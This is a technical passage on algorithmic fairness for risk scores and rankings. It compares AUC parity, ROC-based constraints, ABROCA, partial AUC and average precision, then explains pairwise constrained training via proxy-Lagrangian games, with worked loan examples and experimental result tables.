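Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, conclude that risk scores should be calibrated and have similar AUC within each group, rather than satisfy separation. These two requirements are compatible. In their illustration, two groups with base rates of 2/3 and 1/3 have identical ROC curves and perfectly calibrated scores. They also warn that ranking people directly by such a score can be unfair. For example, if the bank has money for only 50 loans, all 50 go to group a, although 40% of the people who would repay are in group b.

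In a study of depression risk using registry data for more than 400,000 people, within-group AUC ranged from about 0.6 to 0.75. Groups that were harder to predict got less extreme scores, so a programme that selected people in order of predicted risk would reach members of those groups later.

One way to meet both demands is to place them on different outputs. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) does this for classification, requiring calibration of the score and equal error rates for the resulting decisions. For scarce resources, Petersen and colleagues similarly suggest reporting the calibrated risk alongside a separate suggested ranking. The bank could then tell a loan officer that an applicant in group b has a 60% chance of repaying and still rank that applicant level with someone in group a at 80%. The officer would have to decide whether to act on the probability or the ranking.

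## Why equal AUC can hide unequal decisions

AUC reduces a whole ROC curve to one number, but a bank or a court makes decisions at one threshold, which corresponds to a single point on that curve. Two groups can have equal AUCs and still face very different decisions at that threshold.

When two ROC curves have the same area beneath them, the difference between the curves averages zero, so if one is higher somewhere, the other must be higher elsewhere. If both are continuous, they must meet at least once between the endpoints. Vogel and colleagues proved that equal AUCs guarantee only this one meeting point about decisions, and it can be anywhere on the curve, including where nobody would set a threshold.

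The meaning of a point where two groups' ROC curves meet depends on which AUCs are equal. Under BNSP parity in the pooled sense, positives from either group are equally likely to outscore a random negative. Both curves then use the same negatives, so a given false positive rate corresponds to the same threshold for both groups. Where the curves meet, the groups have equal false negative rates (the share of positives that the model rejects). Within-group curves use different negatives, so each group has its own threshold at the meeting point, and the error rates match there only if the base rates are also equal.

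### The credit example

Vogel and colleagues give the example of a bank that lends to everyone who scores above a threshold, which it will choose later. Defaulters have the same score distribution in both groups. Repayers in group 0 mostly score above 0.8, but a few score very low. Repayers in group 1 never score below 0.5 and are spread almost evenly between 0.6 and 1. Group 0's many high scores offset its few low ones, so BNSP parity holds.

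At a threshold of 0.85, the bank rejects 30% of the repayers in group 0 and 60% of those in group 1. These false negative rates match only at a threshold of 0.72, where both are 20%. But at that threshold the bank would also lend to about a quarter of the people who default, which it may not be able to afford.

### Matching the groups at chosen points

Their alternative is to compare the groups' score distributions directly, separately for positives and for negatives. Let $t_\alpha$ be the score that a share $\alpha$ of group 0's positives exceed. The deviation at that point is

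$$\Delta_{G,\alpha} = P\big(\text{score} > t_\alpha \mid \text{positive, group 1}\big) - \alpha.$$

The deviation $\Delta_{H,\alpha}$ is the same quantity for negatives. A ROC-based constraint requires one of these deviations to be zero at a chosen $\alpha$. In the credit example, 70% of group 0's repayers score above 0.85 but 40% of group 1's do, so $\Delta_{G,0.7}=-0.3$. In both groups, 80% of repayers score above 0.72, so $\Delta_{G,0.8}=0$.

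If the threshold were fixed, this would be the equal opportunity constraint from yes/no classification, which averages over individuals. But $t_\alpha$ changes with the model. Vogel and colleagues still maximize AUC, which averages over pairs, minus a penalty for each deviation.

Requiring zero deviation at every $\alpha$, for both positives and negatives, is the separation condition from the previous section, which means equalized odds at every threshold. Vogel and colleagues think this would often ruin the ranking, partly because both groups would need the same within-group ROC curve. A model that can reach an AUC of 0.9 in one group but only 0.7 in the other would have to rank the first group less accurately until the curves matched. It would also have to match the groups at thresholds that the bank will never use.

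They therefore constrain a few points and prove that these control the range between them. If every deviation at the chosen points $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_m$ is at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\max_{\alpha}|\Delta_\alpha| \ \le\ \varepsilon + \frac12\Big(1+\frac{B}{b}\Big)\max_k\,(\alpha_{k+1}-\alpha_k),$$

where 0 and 1 also count as points because the deviation there is always zero. The constants come from a regularity assumption: the density of scores, among positives and among negatives in each group, lies between $b$ and $B$ throughout the range of scores. This rules out both intervals where nobody scores and spikes where many people share a score. Without it, a large part of one group could sit between two chosen points and open a gap that neither point registers.

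For example, suppose the densities vary between 0.5 and 2, and parity is exact at 1/8 and 1/4. The bound then allows a gap of up to 31 percentage points below 1/4, but the same assumption supports a much tighter limit of 7.5 points. As the threshold falls, group 1 gains between a quarter and four times as many people as group 0. A gap that opens quickly can therefore close only slowly, and it must close by the next point where parity is exact.

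The assumption is strong. The credit example violates it because no repayer in group 1 scores below 0.5. Any tool with only a few possible scores, such as COMPAS, also violates it.

### Experiments with both kinds of constraint

Vogel and colleagues trained neural networks with two hidden layers on several data sets. They compared training with no constraint, with an AUC constraint, and with ROC-based constraints at 1/8 and 1/4 for both positives and negatives. On Compas they coded reoffending as the positive label, the reverse of Kallus and Zhou's coding, so a high score harms the defendant. They therefore chose BPSN parity as the AUC constraint, which gives non-reoffenders of both groups the same chance of being outscored by a reoffender.

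They used cross-group parity on the other two data sets in the table. On Adult, the income data, the groups are men and women. On Bank, the label is whether a client takes out a term deposit, and the groups are people aged 25 to 60 and everyone else. The table gives their test results, with deviations as absolute values.

| Data set | Constraint | AUC | Gap between the constrained AUCs | Negatives' deviation at 1/4 | Positives' deviation at 1/4 |
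|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | None | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| | AUC | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| | ROC | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Adult | None | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| | AUC | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| | ROC | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Bank | None | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| | AUC | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| | ROC | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

On Compas, without a constraint, 57% of Black non-reoffenders scored above a threshold that 25% of other non-reoffenders exceeded. Both constraints removed most of this gap and lowered AUC by one or two points. The test set had about 1,900 people, so chance alone could change a deviation by around three points. The Compas results are therefore weak evidence that an AUC constraint falls short.

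The Adult dataset gives stronger evidence. The unconstrained model often ranked a man with a low income above a woman with a high one, and made the opposite mistake much less often. The AUC constraint nearly equalised these errors, but partly by introducing a new bias against men in the top scores. Low-income men still scored higher than low-income women, but high-income women now scored higher than high-income men, and the two differences offset each other in the cross-group AUCs. Only about 11% of high-income men scored above the threshold that 25% of high-income women exceeded. The ROC-based constraints reduced both differences to two points or less, but lowered AUC by four points, compared with two under the AUC constraint.

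On Bank, the AUC constraint raised the positives' deviation from 0.04 to 0.37. The paper describes this model as roughly equalising the positives' scores, which doesn't fit its own numbers. The ROC-based constraints did better but still left a deviation of 0.21 at a point they targeted, five times the deviation with no constraint. They act as penalties, so training can produce a model that violates them if this improves the AUC. The paper reports no error bars for its results on real data.

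Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in radiology in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*. Earlier benchmarks often found similar AUCs for Black and white patients, yet at a shared threshold the models missed more disease in Black patients and raised more false alarms in white patients. In each batch, the paper's training penalty targets the group whose sick patients get the lowest predictions and the group whose healthy patients get the highest, and pushes the scores of sick and healthy patients apart for those groups.

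They measured disparity as one minus the average ratio of the lowest to the highest group rate, for true and false positives. On chest X-rays, disparity fell from 0.335 to 0.153 across age groups and from 0.316 to 0.174 across racial groups, while AUC fell by 0.007. The penalty only rewards better separation where separation is worst and, unlike a ROC-based constraint, does not require equal rates.

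### The area between ROC curves

Gardner, Brooks and Baker proposed a different remedy in 2019: measuring the area between the two groups' ROC curves, or ABROCA. As *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) defines it,

$$\mathrm{ABROCA} = \int_0^1 \big|\mathrm{ROC}_a(t)-\mathrm{ROC}_b(t)\big|\,dt,$$

where $t$ is the false positive rate. The absolute value stops gaps on either side of a crossing from cancelling out. In the previous section's bank, both within-group AUCs are 0.708, but the curves cross at a false positive rate of about 0.31. To the left, group a's curve is up to 10 points higher, and to the right group b's is higher. The ABROCA is 0.032.

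ABROCA compares two groups' ROC curves at equal false positive rates, which the groups usually reach at different scores, so the survey's description of it as a comparison across all thresholds is easy to misread. Lowering every score in group b by 0.1 would leave ABROCA unchanged, because each group's ROC curve depends only on the order of scores within the group. With a threshold of 0.7, the bank approves 67% of the repayers in a and none in b, a difference that can't be seen from the ABROCA of 0.032.

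*Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) instead compares groups at the same threshold. Its measure is the absolute gap in a rate, such as the true positive rate, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For the bank's true positive rates, this average is 0.20. The average can still hide large gaps over part of the range, and here the gap is 0.67 at every threshold between 0.6 and 0.8. The measure also depends on the scale of the scores, so halving every score would halve it without changing anyone's rank.

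ABROCA is also hard to estimate. Random variation makes two estimated curves differ even when the true curves are identical, and because ABROCA uses the absolute value, it counts every such difference as apparent unfairness. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated two groups with the same true AUC of 0.8. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. The bank's 0.032, from 200 applicants, is therefore less than chance would typically produce.

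Borchers (*Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, 2025) proposed a randomization test that shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the shuffled ABROCA exceeds the observed one. With 1,000 test cases split evenly, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only when the groups' AUCs differed by at least 0.1. For a difference of 0.05, the chance was well below 80% even with 2,000 cases, and imbalanced groups or outcomes lowered it further. A finding of "no significant bias" from a small study is therefore weak evidence that bias is absent. The simulated groups differed only in AUC, so the results do not show how well the test detects crossing ROC curves, the case ABROCA was meant for.

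Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, applied such a test to four models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. On 15.9 million answers to maths questions, they compared students who qualify for free school meals with those who don't. ABROCA was 0.018 for three models and 0.023 for the most accurate one, and all four values were statistically significant. Each model's gap in AUC equalled its ABROCA to three decimal places, so one group's curve was lower almost everywhere and ABROCA gave no more information than comparing AUCs.

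At a threshold of 0.5, however, the larger of the two gaps, in true positive rate and false positive rate, was about 0.09 for every model, four to five times the ABROCA. Dang and colleagues prefer ABROCA partly because it differs among the four models, while the gap at the threshold barely does. But the gap at the threshold matters more for a tutoring system that uses a threshold to decide who has mastered a skill.

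Other work adjusts ABROCA or combines it with other measures. *Evaluating AI Group Fairness* (2024) replaces the absolute gap between ROC curves with a relative one, because pairs of curves with similar ABROCA can differ a lot in relative terms. For example, true positive rates of 5% and 10% differ by a factor of two, while rates of 85% and 90% differ by about 6%.

*FairTabGen* (2025), a method for generating synthetic health records, computes a composite fairness score by averaging ABROCA with the gaps in error rate and true positive rate, then subtracting the result from 1. At a threshold of 0.7, the bank's gaps are 0.10 in error rate and 0.67 in true positive rate. Its score would be 0.73 out of 1, even though it approves none of the repayers in b.

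### Partial AUC

Partial AUC compares pairs only within part of the ranking. The usual version is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false positive rate. *FairPOT* argues that clinicians find such limits hard to set. If 3% of patients have a disease, a doctor can more easily decide to look at the 10% with the highest scores. *FairPOT* therefore defines partial AUC as the chance that a positive outscores a negative when both are in the top share $\alpha$ of all scores. The partial cross-group gap compares the two cross-group versions of that chance.

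The top half of the bank's applicants is everyone in group a with a score of 0.8 and everyone in group b with a score of 0.6. Within this half, every repayer in a outscores every defaulter in b, and no repayer in b outscores any defaulter in a. The partial gap is therefore 1, the largest possible, compared with 0.326 over the whole ranking.

Partial AUC compares only people who score above the cutoff. The top quarter of the bank's applicants all belong to group a. *FairPOT* sets a cross-group value to zero when there are no pairs to compare, so both values are zero and the gap between them is zero. A shortlist that excludes group b entirely would therefore appear perfectly fair. Partial AUC needs to be paired with a measure of who reaches the top, such as a ROC-based constraint or a selection rate.

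### Average precision

Average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, emphasises the top of a ranking without a cut-off. It is the mean precision over thresholds set at each positive's score. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, wrote it in a form that shows how it differs from AUC:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=1-E_t\big[\mathrm{FPR}(t)\big],\qquad \mathrm{AP}=1-P(Y=0)\;E_t\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score}>t)}\right],$$

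where $t$ is the score of a random positive. Average precision divides the false positive rate at each threshold by the share of people above it. Mistakes near the top, where that share is small, therefore count for more.

Suppose a ranking has a negative at position $k$ and a positive just below it. Swapping them raises AUC by the same amount for every $k$, but raises average precision in proportion to $j/(k(k+1))$, where $j$ is the number of positives from the top of the ranking through the swapped one. This factor is 1/2 for a swap at position 1, and 1/30 for a swap at position 9 that involves the third positive.

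The higher swap adds more when precision falls steadily down the list, as it usually does for a good model. McDermott and colleagues state that the higher swap always adds more, but in a list of five negatives, then six positives, one negative and one positive, the lower swap adds more (7/156 against 1/30).

This emphasis favours groups with a high base rate, because their members fill the top of the ranking. McDermott and colleagues proved that if scores are calibrated in the low-prevalence group and its base rate shrinks towards zero, the most valuable swap almost certainly involves two members of the other group. They then simulated groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, shuffling the scores slightly in 15 ways at each step and keeping the best result. Both groups' AUCs rose when they judged results by AUC, but the low-prevalence group's AUC fell when they judged by average precision. That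 group's AUC is very noisy because it had 100 members and so only about one positive, although they averaged over 20 samples.

One study used four real data sets to check whether models with high average precision also tended to rank the high-prevalence group better. When the groups' base rates differed a lot, this tendency was stronger than for models with high AUC. The results were mixed when base rates were similar. The case against selecting models by average precision is therefore strongest when base rates are far apart.

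Average precision is hard to compare between groups with different base rates, because a random ranking scores about the base rate. In the bank example, average precision is 0.73 in group a and 0.55 in group b, although the within-group AUCs are equal. Nearly all of that gap comes from the groups' base rates of 60% and 40%. When a scarce resource should reach the highest-risk people in every group, McDermott and colleagues recommend metrics that give more weight to mistakes near the top of each group's own ranking.

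## Training with pairwise constraints as a two-player game

The reductions approach to fair classification needs a separate cost for each person. AUC has no such cost, but it does have one for each pair of people. Narasimhan and colleagues used this to train ranking models under fairness constraints. They treated each pair as one example with a yes/no answer, so the methods built for classifiers apply to pairs instead of people.

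### Pairs as examples

Take every pair of applicants in which the first repaid a loan and the second defaulted. A scoring function $f$ orders the pair correctly if $f(x)-f(x')>0$, which is a yes/no decision about the pair. Let $S_{ij}$ be the set of pairs whose repayer belongs to group $i$ and whose defaulter belongs to group $j$. The pair accuracy is then

$$A_{ij}(f)=E\big[\mathbf 1\{f(x)-f(x')>0\}\ \big|\ (x,x')\in S_{ij}\big],$$

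the share of yes answers in one subset of the pairs. (The formula counts ties as errors, where earlier sections counted them as half.)

The bank from the section on AUC has 10,000 pairs of one repayer and one defaulter. In 3,600 of them the repayer comes from group a and the defaulter from b, and the bank's scores order 3,200 of these correctly (0.889). In 1,600 the repayer comes from b and the defaulter from a, and the scores order 900 correctly (0.5625). Labels and group membership determine which pairs are in each subset, and the model can't change either, so a limit on the difference between two pair accuracies is an ordinary rate constraint. AUC is the yes rate over all 10,000 pairs, so the objective and the constraint are both averages over pairs.

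The model can't order each pair independently, because it ranks everyone by a single score. For example, it can't rank Ann above Bob, Bob above Carl and Carl above Ann. With a linear score $f(x)=w\cdot x$, the order of a pair depends only on $w\cdot(x-x')$, so the ranking model is a linear classifier whose input is the difference between two people's features.

A developer can limit the pairs to items that are ranked against each other, such as a search engine's results for the same query. The labels can also be ratings instead of yes or no, with the higher-rated item first in each pair.

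### Equal accuracies or the best worst case

Narasimhan and colleagues proposed two training problems. The first maximises AUC and limits the gaps between cross-group accuracies to a slack $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_f\ \mathrm{AUC}(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad A_{ij}(f)-A_{kl}(f)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for all } i\ne j,\ k\ne l.$$

The second maximises the lowest of AUC and the cross-group accuracies, which they call robust optimisation:

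$$\max_{f,\,\xi}\ \xi\quad\text{subject to}\quad \xi\le\mathrm{AUC}(f),\ \ \xi\le A_{ij}(f)\ \text{ for all } i\ne j.$$

With three groups there are six cross-group accuracies, so the first problem has 30 constraints and the second has seven.

Suppose the bank can use only two scoring functions, its original one and one that adds 0.2 to every score in group b. (Ties count as half here, as before.)

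| Scoring function | AUC | a's repayers over b's defaulters | b's repayers over a's defaulters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.750 | 0.889 | 0.5625 | 0.326 |
| 0.2 added in b | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.750 | −0.083 |
| Original 23% of the time | 0.711 | 0.717 | 0.707 | 0.010 |

With a slack of 0.01, neither function is acceptable alone, and the best solution is the randomized one in the last row. The worst-case problem has almost the same solution, with the original function used 21% of the time. The two problems can differ much more than this, because lowering the higher accuracy helps satisfy a limit on the gap but never helps raise the lowest accuracy.

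The Lagrangian game from classification finds the mixture by penalizing the gap. When the multiplier on the gap is 0.122, the two scoring functions have the same penalized objective value, and at any other multiplier one of them is better. At 0.122, each pair with a repayer from group a and a defaulter from group b counts 0.66 times as much as it did without the penalty, and each pair of the opposite kind counts 1.76 times as much. Both training problems are therefore a search for the right weights on the different kinds of pair, which the developer would otherwise have to tune by hand.

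### Why the two players need different functions

The pair accuracies are step functions of the model's parameters. A small change to the parameters usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the accuracies don't change and their gradient is zero. Gradient descent needs a surrogate. Write $d=f(x)-f(x')$ for the margin of a pair. The hinge function gives an upper bound $\max(0,1+d)$ on the indicator and a lower bound $\min(1,d)$. A surrogate for the gap in favour of a uses the upper bound where the gap adds accuracy and the lower bound where it subtracts:

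$$\tilde\Delta_{ab}=E_{S_{ab}}\big[\max(0,1+d)\big]-E_{S_{ba}}\big[\min(1,d)\big]\ \ge\ \Delta_{ab}=A_{ab}-A_{ba}.$$

The surrogate overstates the gap. For the bank's original scores, it is 1.33, while the true gap is 0.326. Adding 0.2 to the scores in b lowers the surrogate only to 0.93, although the true gap then favours b. If both players used the surrogate, the player that sets the penalty weights would keep penalising the model for favouring a.

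No scoring function can satisfy both surrogate constraints if the slack is less than 1. For every value of $d$, $\max(0,1+d)-\min(1,d)$ is at least 1, so the surrogates for the two directions of the gap add up to at least 2. At least one of them is therefore always at least 1.

Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, found a way around this. Only the player that trains the model needs a gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The player that sets the multipliers needs only the size of each violation, which it can find by counting. Their *proxy-Lagrangian* therefore gives the players different functions:

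$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal L_{\text{model}}&=\lambda_0\,\tilde\ell(f)+\lambda_{ab}\big(\tilde\Delta_{ab}-\varepsilon\big)+\lambda_{ba}\big(\tilde\Delta_{ba}-\varepsilon\big),\\ \mathcal L_{\text{mult}}&=\lambda_{ab}\big(\Delta_{ab}-\varepsilon\big)+\lambda_{ba}\big(\Delta_{ba}-\varepsilon\big).\end{aligned}$$

Here $\tilde\ell$ is the average hinge loss $\max(0,1-d)$ over all pairs, which stands in for $1-\mathrm{AUC}$. The three weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The model player minimises the first function and the multiplier player maximises the second. Training then runs as follows:

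1. All three weights start at one third.
2. The model player takes a gradient step on its own function, with the hinge surrogates.
3. The multiplier player counts how many pairs of each kind the current model orders correctly and works out the true gaps. It raises the weight on a violated constraint. If both constraints hold with room to spare, weight moves back to the ranking loss.
4. The loop returns to step 2, and the program saves the model at regular intervals.

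Narasimhan and colleagues ran 2,500 rounds and saved 100 models. They then used a linear program to find the best mixture of a few of them.

### What the equilibrium guarantees

In the ordinary Lagrangian game, one player's gain is the other's loss, but this no longer holds when the players optimize different functions. Finding a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its choice, is then computationally intractable in general. Cotter and colleagues showed in their longer paper, *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, that a weaker condition, which they call a semi-coarse correlated equilibrium, is enough. In this equilibrium, the model player could not have done noticeably better over all the rounds with any one fixed model, and the multiplier player could not have gained noticeably from any swapping rule of the form "whenever I put weight on this, put it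 on that instead".

The swapping condition leads directly to the fairness guarantee. Consider the rule that moves all the weight on the ranking loss to the constraint on $\Delta_{ab}$. In round $t$ this would have gained the multiplier player $\lambda_0^{(t)}(\Delta_{ab}(f_t)-\varepsilon)$. If no rule gains more than $\nu$ on average, then

$$\frac1T\sum_t \lambda_0^{(t)}\big(\Delta_{ab}(f_t)-\varepsilon\big)\le\nu .$$

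Now draw one of the models at random, with probability proportional to its $\lambda_0^{(t)}$. Dividing by the average weight $\bar\lambda_0$ shows that the expected gap is at most $\varepsilon+\nu/\bar\lambda_0$, and $\nu$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ as the number of rounds $T$ grows. The draw favours models from rounds in which the constraints held, because the ranking loss had more weight then. (Narasimhan and colleagues restate the theorem with equal probabilities, but the argument needs these weights.)

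The guarantee applies to the average over draws. In the bank's mixture, each ranking comes from a function that favours a by 0.33 or one that favours b by 0.08, and only the average meets the slack. As in classification, there may be no single model that the game can converge to. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan give an example with a strictly concave objective on a rectangle, where the model player's best reply to any multipliers is one of the four corners, and every corner violates a constraint.

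The accuracy guarantee is weaker. It compares the randomized model with the best model that satisfies the *surrogate* constraints. When gaps are limited in both directions, no model can satisfy the hinge constraints above with a slack below 1, so the guarantee is vacuous. The usual proof that $\bar\lambda_0$ is bounded away from zero also assumes that such a model exists, although a developer can compute $\bar\lambda_0$ after training. The theorem further assumes convex surrogates, so it doesn't cover neural networks trained by gradient descent. The evidence for the method's accuracy therefore comes from experiments.

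### Does the true violation matter in practice?

Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan tested the idea on the Adult income data with linear classifiers. They required the true positive rate of each of four groups (women, men, Black people and white people) to be at least 95% of the overall rate. With no constraint, the test error was 14.2% and the rate for Black people was 82% of the overall rate. When both players used the hinge, the rate for Black people rose to 126% of the overall rate and the error rose to 16.3%. With the proxy-Lagrangian, the rate for Black people was 95% of the overall rate and the error was 14.4%.

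The longer paper tested seven data sets and found a smaller effect. Cotter and colleagues expected the hinge to over-constrain more than it did, and called the practical gain inconclusive. In one problem, deciding whether two listings describe the same business, test error was 25.4% with the hinge and 19.8% with the proxy. But the worst violation on test data was 0.028 with the hinge and 0.090 with the proxy. An over-strict surrogate leaves a safety margin, which helps keep violations small on new data.

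They also found that the best single saved model was never strictly worse than the final mixture. This helps a bank that can't defend choosing its scoring function at random, but no theorem covers the single model.

In the same paper's Adult experiment, the proxy version's worst violation on test data was 0.056, as large as with no constraint. The training set held only 345 Black people with high incomes, so the model could satisfy the constraint there and fail it elsewhere. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) proposed giving the multiplier player a separate validation set, so that the model player never trains on the data that determine the multipliers. The paper's bound on the violation depends on the size of the validation set and not on how complex the model is, which matters most for large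 networks. A separate set doesn't help if it also has few members of the group.

### Regression and continuous attributes

For regression, Narasimhan and colleagues replace AUC with mean squared error and keep the constraint on pairs. They form pairs from the whole data set and call a pair correct if the person with the higher outcome gets the higher prediction. The objective is an average over people, and the constraint is an average over pairs. The constraint depends only on the order of predictions, so a model can meet it and still predict badly, for example by halving every prediction, and only the squared error discourages this.

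A pairwise constraint can correct a fault in the objective. For example, jazz fans might rate jazz recordings with four or five stars, while critics rate classical recordings anywhere from one to five. Squared errors are larger for classical music, so training concentrates on it. Requiring equal within-group pair accuracy makes the model order jazz recordings as accurately as classical ones.

Most fairness constraints require separate groups, but an attribute such as age is a number. Splitting ages into narrow bands leaves few people in each, and wide bands treat a 39-year-old and a 40-year-old as members of different groups. Pairs avoid the bands. For an attribute $z$, the two accuracies are

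$$A_>=P\big(f(x)>f(x')\mid y>y',\ z>z'\big),\qquad A_<=P\big(f(x)>f(x')\mid y>y',\ z<z'\big),$$

and the constraint limits the difference between them. Suppose two borrowers repaid, one aged 60 with a score of 0.5 and one aged 30 with 0.8. Two defaulted, one aged 45 with 0.6 and one aged 25 with 0.3. In three of the four pairs the repayer is the older person, and the scores order two of the three correctly. In the fourth the repayer is younger, and the order is right. So $A_>=2/3$ and $A_<=1$, and the scores favour the young.

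The constraint only compares accuracy on pairs where the older person repays with accuracy on pairs where the younger person repays. A score that underrates people in their forties loses accuracy on pairs where they repay and the other person defaults, whether that person is younger or older. These errors lower both accuracies, so they can cancel in the comparison. The constraint also gives a pair aged 30 and 31 the same weight as a pair aged 25 and 65.

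### Ranking experiments

Narasimhan and colleagues trained on half of each data set, chose settings on a quarter and tested on the rest. Each constraint had a slack of 0.01. They compared their two methods with several others:

- Reweighting the pairs to balance the label proportions of the two groups.
- Kallus and Zhou's transform of a trained model's scores.
- A fixed penalty, proposed by Beutel and colleagues in 2019, on the correlation between group membership and the score difference within a pair.

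Each cell gives the test AUC, with the gap between the constrained accuracies in brackets.

| Data | No constraint | Constrained | Worst-case | Fixed penalty | Score transform | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.92 (0.28) | 0.86 (0.01) | 0.86 (0.02) | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.91 (0.12) | 0.92 (0.28) |
| Business matching | 0.70 (0.06) | 0.68 (0.00) | 0.68 (0.07) | 0.69 (0.05) | 0.66 (0.00) | 0.70 (0.06) |
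| Wikipedia comments | 0.97 (0.10) | 0.96 (0.01) | 0.94 (0.02) | 0.95 (0.01) | 0.97 (0.04) | 0.97 (0.01) |
| W3C experts | 0.53 (0.96) | 0.54 (0.10) | 0.54 (0.14) | 0.55 (0.09) | 0.45 (0.65) | 0.54 (0.90) |
| Crime | 0.93 (0.18) | 0.81 (0.04) | 0.86 (0.04) | 0.91 (0.10) | – | – |

The simulated data have 5,000 queries with 11 candidates each. One candidate per query is the right answer, and about one in ten candidates belongs to the minority group. Constrained training removed nearly all of the gap but lowered AUC by six points, partly because it ordered the majority group's pairs less accurately.

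The business data are a company's own set of 17,069 pairs, each with a relevant and an irrelevant result for the same query. The groups are chain and independent businesses, and the constraint compares each group's relevant results with all irrelevant ones. Worst-case training raised accuracy for both groups (from 0.767 to 0.804 for chains and from 0.706 to 0.733 for independents), but the gap between them didn't shrink. Accuracy fell on results that belong to neither group, which lowered the overall AUC.

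The Wikipedia dataset contains 127,820 discussion-page comments labelled as toxic or not. The two groups are comments that contain the word "gay", 55% of which are toxic, and all other comments, 9% of which are toxic. Reweighting alone reduced the gap to 0.014 without lowering AUC. Constrained training reduced it to 0.010 but lowered AUC by a point, which hardly justifies the more complex method.

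The W3C data cover 48 topics with 200 candidate experts each, and the groups are men and women. The unconstrained model ranked almost every woman above almost every man. A female expert outscored a male non-expert 99% of the time, but a male expert outscored a female non-expert only 3% of the time. Constrained training reduced the gap from 0.96 to 0.10 and raised AUC slightly, which the researchers attribute to less overfitting. The fixed penalty did a little better on both measures, but the test set has only 12 topics, so a difference of 0.01 is not evidence that either method is better. An AUC of 0.55 also means that none of the models ranks experts much better than chance.

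The crime data cover the US communities used in the sections on squared loss. Here the model ranks communities with high crime rates above the rest, and the protected attribute, the percentage of Black residents, is continuous. Constrained training cut the gap from 0.18 to 0.04 but lowered AUC from 0.93 to 0.81. Worst-case training reached the same gap with a higher AUC, 0.86.

An extra test on the simulated data shows this failure more clearly. Constraining the within-group accuracies as well as the cross-group ones lowered AUC from 0.92 to 0.75. Worst-case training gave an AUC of 0.89, with the same largest gap (0.05) and higher accuracy on all four kinds of pair. A much better linear model was therefore available, so most of the 17-point loss came from the training method and was not needed for fairness. In a third test, with three groups, the constrained model had a smaller gap than the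 worst-case model (0.03 against 0.07) but a much lower AUC (0.72 against 0.91).

They also tried Singh and Joachims' method, which re-ranks each list to equalise exposure. It had an AUC of 0.88 and a gap of 0.14 on the simulated data. It failed on W3C, with an AUC of 0.37 and a gap of 0.85, and for most lists there no re-ranking could meet its constraint without slack. The poor pairwise result is unsurprising because the method targets a different kind of fairness.

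### Regression experiments

The regression results favour constrained training more. The model predicts undergraduate grades for 27,234 law students, and the constraint covers pairs of a man and a woman. Constrained training raised squared error only from 0.142 to 0.143 and cut the gap from 0.30 to 0.02. Without the constraint, the student with higher grades got the higher prediction in 49% of pairs when that student was the man and 80% when it was the woman. With the constraint, the figures were 65% and 67%. Accuracy within each gender stayed at about 65%, so the constraint seems mainly to have shifted men's predictions relative to women's. The fixed penalty was worse on both measures, with an error of 0.167 and a gap of 0.06.

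On the crime rates themselves, the gap fell from 0.33 to 0.03 and the squared error rose from 0.021 to 0.028. The fixed penalty reached a gap of 0.02 with an error of 0.033. The unconstrained model ordered 90% of pairs correctly when the community with more Black residents had the higher crime rate, and 58% when it had the lower one. The constraint lowered the first figure to 78% and raised the second to 75%, so the gap closed partly because the model got worse at the pairs it had ordered well.

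### Constraints or fixed penalties?

The penalty in these experiments is fixed, so a developer cannot choose how large a gap it leaves. The gap was 0.01 on the Wikipedia comments and 0.10 on the crime ranking. An adjustable penalty would give some control, and later work has compared that option with constraints.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that fixed penalties are the wrong default for requirements that a model must meet. One reason is the problem in the bank example, where no single penalty weight picks out the mixture. They illustrate it with a one-variable problem: minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x\le 0.5$. The solution is $x=\pi/6$. The penalised objective $\cos x+c\sin x$ is concave, so its minimum is always at an end of the interval. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum violates the constraint. If $c$ is above 1,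 the minimum is at $x=0$, which satisfies the constraint by far more than necessary and has the worst possible value of the original objective. Adjusting the multiplier during training reaches $\pi/6$, but only with a damping term to prevent oscillation.

Their second reason is that penalty weights are hard to tune. In a classification task, the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The multiplier method, with the same 20 values as step sizes, came that close for 15 of them. It reached 84% accuracy, while the penalty that came closest to the target gave 74%. They concede that a finer search between weights of 1 and 2.15 might well find a good penalty, so the experiment shows that tuning is laborious, not that it must fail. They also accept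 that a penalty suits a preference with no clear threshold, and that neither approach guarantees that a model will meet the requirement on new data.

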